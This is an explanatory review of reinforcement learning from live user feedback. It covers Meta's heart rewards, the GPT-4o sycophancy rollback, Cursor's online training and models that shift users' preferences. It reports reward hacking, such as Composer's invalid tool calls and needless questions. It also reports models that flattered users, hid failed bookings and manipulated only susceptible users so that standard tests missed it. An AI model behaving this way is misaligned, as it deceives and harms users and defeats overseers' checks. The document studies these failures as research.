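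A developer can choose a discount without knowing what caused the change. The company could fit several versions with different discounts to its comparisons up to November and see which best predicts December's. In the example with the large reversal, 100 December comparisons would be enough to show that equal weighting is wrong, but not to choose between discounts of 0.7 and 0.5.

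## Training on reactions from live users

People react to a popular product constantly, so a developer who trains on those reactions doesn't have to guess whether last year's comparisons are out of date. The reactions also come from the people the product serves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid labelers follow guidelines written by researchers, while users may care about other things.

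Reactions are easy to collect but hard to learn from. Most users never leave one, and those who do often react within seconds, before trying the advice. Some would lower their rating after trying it. Users also see only one reply. If an employee gives the email assistant's draft a thumbs-up, the company doesn't learn whether another draft would have gotten one too, or whether the employee was just glad to be finished.

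The lack of comparisons may be a fairly small problem. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair, and labeled it good if the original labelers had preferred it and bad if they had preferred the other. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on full pairs. But the original labelers had seen both replies, so their labels probably contained more information than a thumbs-up from someone who saw only one.

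Reactions can also depend on things that have little to do with quality. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes push notifications for videos. People are much more likely to click on a notification that mentions a pop idol or a specific number, so a model rewarded for clicks could learn to add names and numbers that the video doesn't contain. The developers therefore held off on reinforcement learning and used their reward model only to choose between finished notifications.

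### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues at Meta collected a million messages, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict which messages had one. On 5,000 later conversations, the model gave a message with a heart a higher score than a message without one about 85% of the time.

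The researchers then checked whether the scores could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. None of these versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show what would happen after such training.

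Next they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
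|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so even a million prompts measure a small gain imprecisely. The baseline would have received about 1,000 hearts and the middle version about 1,097. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from under 1% to about 19%, assuming that every prompt is independent. One person can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The evidence for the 28% gain is much stronger.

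Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The gaps in score are easier to interpret. With a gap of 0.25 points, labelers would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, and with a gap of 0.07, about 52%.

The safety losses occurred because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the heart model gave refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

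The version with the largest weight on hearts also began ending conversations for no reason, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts, though. If a message containing "bye" remains twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the number of hearts, but the total rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

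This differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where the proxy score kept rising after the true score had started to fall. Here the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, which is consistent with the actual increases of 9.7% and 28%. The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well, but hearts are poor evidence of a good answer. Han and colleagues found that their model was bad at telling true replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

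They limited the problem by choosing a smaller weight. They also suggest counting hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, so a cheerful goodbye in the middle of a conversation would earn no reward from hearts. They leave this to future work.

Another Meta team later relied much less on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so the team used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. In the end it used only two of the predictions, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help choose replies for the model to imitate. The team calls reinforcement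 learning from such signals an open research question.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the chatbot even praised the potential of a café serving soggy cereal, which a user had proposed as a joke.

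OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

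This can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

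Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that the danger is greatest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who asks about their own idea for a café would like to hear that it will succeed, while a contractor rating the same reply has no stake in the café.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, although none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest kept the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions,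 and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would show how much that data contributed.

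OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But that version was sycophantic too; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

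OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company had changed how it used feedback, but doesn't say how. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common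 among paying users. The live figures are better evidence, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar offline test.

OpenAI kept learning from live users. According to the same document, GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, trains continuously on signals such as how often users switch models and which replies they prefer. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

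### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers react to suggestions in Cursor's code editor simply by working. The editor's Tab model predicts the user's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

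0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Training had mostly removed the ones they would have rejected.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that each cycle takes about five hours:

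1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model.
3. The new version goes through automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark.
4. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases it to users.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or close to it. According to Jackson and colleagues, each update needs a large batch because the reward is noisy, and older data would make over-optimisation more likely.

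In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor published no baseline rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter to a programmer.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. It works by calling tools, such as one that reads a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Each failed attempt made a real attempt less likely and so raised the probability of other outputs, including invalid calls, even though the discarded examples had no direct effect on that probability. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

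In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 point and a question earns nothing. An edit with a 30% chance of being good is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so asking a question scores better on average. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit questions to those cases, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. They noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

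Tab's reward is similar, since showing nothing also earns zero. That suits Tab, because a programmer can keep typing when no suggestion appears. But if Composer does nothing when asked to fix a bug, the user still has the bug.

Live training supplements practice in simulated environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 with reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its coding tools, rewarding it for success, brevity and elegance.

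### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and object when the product stops helping. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

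That "if" matters a great deal, because the reward did not capture what users wanted in either of Cursor's examples. Needless questions may well have annoyed users, but the reward did not penalize them, and it was Cursor's staff who noticed that edits were disappearing.

GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument because users' approval was the misleading signal. Thumbs ratings favoured agreeable replies, and the people in the A/B test liked the result. Comparing the two would not have revealed the problem, since both measured whether users were pleased.

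Users exposed the problem by complaining and sharing absurd examples, and OpenAI acted within about two days of the full release. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, after everyone had the update. A less extreme version would have been easier to miss. The March version had been in use for about a month before Altman publicly called it sycophantic too.

Cursor's argument is stronger where users soon discover mistakes for themselves. A programmer finds out that code doesn't run, even if the assistant said it would. Someone who is told that a business idea is brilliant may not discover for a year that it isn't, and might then attribute the failure to something else, such as the location.

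### What A/B tests can show

Random assignment makes the two groups in an A/B test alike on average, apart from the model they use. If one group gives more hearts, the model is very likely the reason. Comparing this month's hearts with last month's can't show that, because the users and their requests may have changed as well.

However, the test covers only what somebody decided to measure. OpenAI said that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to detect sycophancy in enough detail. Averages also hide rare harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change an average rating. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs.

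Tests on live users also cover only a limited period. Nie and colleagues ran theirs for seven days, and seven of the eight models they released increased engagement, with a largest gain of 19.4% on their measure of engagement depth. This is direct evidence of success if the aim is to have people chat more that week. But they also describe the product's conversations as being about social connection and well-being, and a week of usage figures is weak evidence about either.

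The test can also affect people outside it. The company could randomly assign employees to two versions of the email assistant and find that they prefer the one that blames the supplier for every delay, while the suppliers would have no way to rate either version.

### Slower signals

A developer could wait for evidence that is harder to influence with a pleasant tone. The table compares signals by how long they take to arrive, and its last column lists ways each signal could improve without the model doing better work.

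| Signal | Typical delay | How it could improve without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Seconds | Flattery or a cheerful goodbye |
| User continues the chat | Up to 10 minutes | Leaving out something the user needs |
| User comes back the next day | A day | Flattery or habit |
| User is still active in the second week | 8 to 14 days | Habit or lack of an alternative |
| Merged code stays unchanged | Months | Code that nobody uses or dares to touch |

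Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days later. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, but ten points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. The researchers did not report whether the versions that earned more hearts also kept more users. They also warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies, so it would be difficult to use as a reward.

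Rewarding retention can also favour flattery. Employees who described the test of the GPT-4o update said that it brought people back more often. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. A measure based on return visits would count that flattery as a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but heavy use does not prove that a chatbot is doing people good.

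Code that survives looks like a better signal, because programmers have reason to change code that doesn't work. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. When every merged contribution counted equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a person's to be modified at any given time.

But the result depends on the method of analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed code from the same projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole contributions. Code from agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Code from Devin, an agent that works with less supervision, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when the researchers treated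 every line as independent. That number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce, when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together.

These studies compare agents with people. A developer would instead compare two versions of the same agent, and a flawed measure might still rank those correctly. Using the measure as a training reward is riskier. For example, if every line counted equally, an agent could increase its reward by adding long files that nobody has a reason to open.

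Survival data also arrives too late for Cursor's method. Rahman and colleagues followed code for at least five months. In that time, Cursor could release about 720 versions of Composer at five hours per cycle. A developer could train a model to predict whether code will survive from what users do in the first hour, but would have to keep checking the predictions, because an agent trained on them might learn to make edits that the model wrongly predicts will survive. Simulated users would shorten the wait, but an agent can learn to manipulate them too.

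Jackson and colleagues expect some of the delay to come from agents taking on longer tasks. Users would return every few hours or less often and judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor would then have fewer reactions to learn from, but each should reveal more about whether the work was good.

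## When the system changes the preferences it is scored by

An assistant can adapt to a change in its users' preferences or cause one, and the users' ratings may look the same either way. For example, employees might come to prefer bulleted emails on their own or because the assistant kept using bullets.

A comparison group can separate the two cases. Suppose the company gives the assistant to a random half of its employees, and everyone judges the same pairs of drafts in January and again in June. The share preferring bullets rises from 40% to 65% among employees with the assistant and from 40% to 50% among the others. About 10 points of the 25-point rise would have happened anyway, and the assistant caused the other 15. It may have caused more, since employees without the assistant still receive emails it wrote.

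The risk grows as systems learn more about each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve people's wishes while gradually shifting those wishes in commercially or politically valuable directions.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the reward function change too, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences,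 beliefs and moods. It has two main parts:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

R(s, a, s′; θ)

The upper expression is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′. The lower expression is the reward a person in state θ would give that step. The same step can earn different rewards under different values of θ, so someone has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

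In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Action | Reward from natural Bob | Reward from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob's preferences at each step determine the reward for that step, roughly as when a recommender system learns from clicks. Influencing Bob lowers the reward by 100 at the first step and raises it by 100 at every later step.

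| Number of steps | Total from always showing conspiracy theories | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he was before the system influenced him would object to every step, but his preferences are used to score only the first one.

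The result depends on the scores each Bob gives. Natural Bob should arguably give the first step a much lower score if he dreads what follows, and over ten steps, a score below −800 would make doing nothing the better policy. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could continue this indefinitely. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is disputed. The example proves that a reasonable-looking objective can reward unwanted influence, but it doesn't show how often real systems face such incentives.

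### Locking preferences in

If every step is scored by Bob's initial preferences and he starts in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest for some other reason, the best policy would be to win him back, because his change of mind doesn't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring Bob's preferences again might not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

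In a milder version, an assistant that writes only long emails gives employees little chance to show that they now want short ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied strongly to people's past preferences will fit worse and worse as the world changes.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition does best by encouraging him to write and never letting him stop. But once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and would give each further step a score of −10.

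### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count. The last two columns show the best policy for each when Bob starts in his natural state and Derek hasn't started writing.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
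| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for this step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
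| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence on them allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the developer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Real-time, final and myopic reward all use preferences that the system may already have shaped. Final reward is the most permissive of this influence. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 because the converted Bob scores the result, whereas doing nothing earns 10. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward in that people judge a reply after reading it, so a model can get a higher reward by persuading them that the reply is good. Under myopic reward, the system would not convert natural Bob, but it would keep giving conspiracy theories to a Bob who was already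 converted.

Initial reward and natural shifts reward both score the system by preferences it hasn't influenced. Natural shifts reward also lets those preferences develop over time, which avoids lock-in. But under both objectives the system still steers Derek into poetry, because it can satisfy his ambition only by giving him a life that changes him. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by banning all influence, including good influence. In most of the paper's examples, this ban leaves the system with nothing to do.

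Privileged reward works well if the developer picks the right preferences, but choosing them was the problem to begin with.

ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Replacing one step of inaction with conspiracy theories raises the total by 200 for the converted Bob but lowers it by 110 for natural Bob, so the policy fails. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test and would probably be chosen in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that if no other policy passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

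They conclude that there may be no simple solution. A developer can be cautious and risk building a system that does very little, or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh a person's past and future selves against each other.

### Whether later preferences have authority

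This conclusion depends on the premise that people's later approval doesn't automatically justify changing them. Bob's case supports that premise. As a conspiracy theorist, he approves of what the system did, but successful manipulation would always produce that approval, so his approval can't show that the influence was acceptable.

The paper's personal trainer example is harder. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with natural Bob and energised Diana, but Diana's rewards are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only these rewards can support both choices. Some would side with tired Diana, because they think the trainer should respect a refusal.

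The premise therefore holds, but a system shouldn't automatically defer to earlier preferences either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change what people want, often for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes, which a system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore.

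Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change people. Three of them apply directly to these examples:

- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person doesn't regret what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under some baseline, both at each step and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the person's factual mistakes don't get worse.

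After his conversion, Bob would pass the test of reflective endorsement. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the conspiracy theories were false, but it wouldn't protect Derek, who knew that poetry might make him unhappy. Bounded influence could protect both, but somebody has to choose the limit and the baseline against which influence is measured. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change. Their framework makes these choices explicit but doesn't settle them.

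### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on users' ratings would teach it to manipulate those users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied to simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated the replies. The researchers then updated the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs of replies.

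| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | The user trying the act and having a good experience | To leave out the dangers, so more users tried it |
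| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice setting is most like Bob's, because the model influences the user early in the conversation and gets better ratings later. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the users already wanted approval, so the model was exploiting their preferences more than changing them.

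Next, the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest gave sensible ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to treat everyone else properly. Training would favour this because it raises the average rating. Suppose a harmful reply gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but giving it only to the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. In the main experiment, the users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

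Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

The remedies had mixed results:

- **More safety training.** Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The models did better on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
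- **An AI judge with a veto.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each update. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions was best throughout. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn from borderline conversations that got through.

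The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the prompts that determined how the simulated users rated replies. The experiment shows what can happen if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users reward them. Williams and colleagues considered a test on real users too costly and ethically difficult, since it would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might harm people. They cite a study by another group, published at about the same time, in which RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

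### Evidence from real users

The GPT-4o update suggested that users' ratings can make a model more flattering, but flattery need not change what anyone wants or believes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of deeper influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

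The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and also in those where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

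We would expect this if people mark down influence they notice and approve of influence they don't. It resembles Bob's case, in which the converted Bob gives the high scores. But the study was observational and had no ratings of alternative replies to the same people. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The study also didn't test whether training on these ratings would make the problem worse.

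Controlled experiments can measure influence more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health. This design can show that a model influenced people, but not that the model learned to do so from their ratings.

### Shorter horizons

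If the system plans only two steps ahead, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist doesn't increase its total reward. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. Carroll and colleagues proved that long horizons can encourage such changes in a simple class of DR-MDPs with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, maximising real-time reward favours the change whenever the horizon is long enough.

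But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. A recommender system optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users lose trust in its recommendations. A longer horizon counts the later losses against clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A system with a very short horizon is also less useful. For example, it would get little reward for giving a student a difficult exercise whose benefits appear next week.

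Experiments so far provide little evidence about the size of this effect. Williams and colleagues found serious manipulation in conversations of one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, but training was unstable, so a better algorithm might give a different result.

### Ratings by third parties

A developer could instead have other people judge the replies. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can use only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection is weaker when annotators rate their own conversations with the model, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

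Outsiders can still miss things. If they can't see that a booking failed, they will believe the same lie as the user. They also know less about what the user needs, so they might mark down a blunt email that the employee had good reason to want. And if the company asks employees in another office to judge the drafts, those employees will stop being independent once they start using the assistant too.

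Moving away from raw user ratings may remove an incentive to influence people without creating an incentive to avoid influencing them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could undermine a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The share of harmful picks changed little as the reward model chose from more replies. The AI judge that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

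### Judgements after reflection

Asking people again later can reveal harms they have since noticed, but it may miss harms they still don't recognize. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on a distorted belief expressed no regret and continued to believe it.

Careful reasoning may not be enough either. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who starts out 50% sure of a true claim. Each round has four steps:

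1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current confidence.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. It either reports one of them at random or, with a set probability, says whatever best supports the user's opinion, true or not.
4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine evidence with existing beliefs.

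The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot only agreed with each statement as it came and had no goal of convincing the user.

Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the chatbot's two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and a fully sycophantic chatbot reports that piece. When the user voices the true opinion, both pieces support the falsehood 16% of the time. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the evidence they hear supports it, even though every statement is true.

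Warning users also helped only partly. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to be misled, but moderate sycophancy still raised the risk because it was harder to spot than constant agreement. Combining the warning with a truthful chatbot didn't remove the risk either, because selective truths are harder to recognise than inventions.

In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) uses this result to argue that long conversations can drift even when the user is rational. Yao says that a model's guesses about what the user needs stay in the conversation and shape its later guesses, so its replies depend less and less on the latest message. In Yao's hypothetical example, a tired employee repeatedly refuses to write a report. The assistant treats each refusal as a reason to try a more persuasive approach, and the employee eventually gives in.

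The simulation supports only part of this argument. It shows that a rational user's beliefs can drift, which matters for training because people's beliefs affect their ratings. But the simulated chatbot responds directly to the user's latest statement, which is almost the opposite of the mechanism Yao describes. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas a real person can ask a friend or look something up. Yao's paper is conceptual and reports no new data, but a developer could test its central claim by giving a model the same refusal with and without the preceding conversation and checking whether a long history makes the model less likely to accept the refusal.
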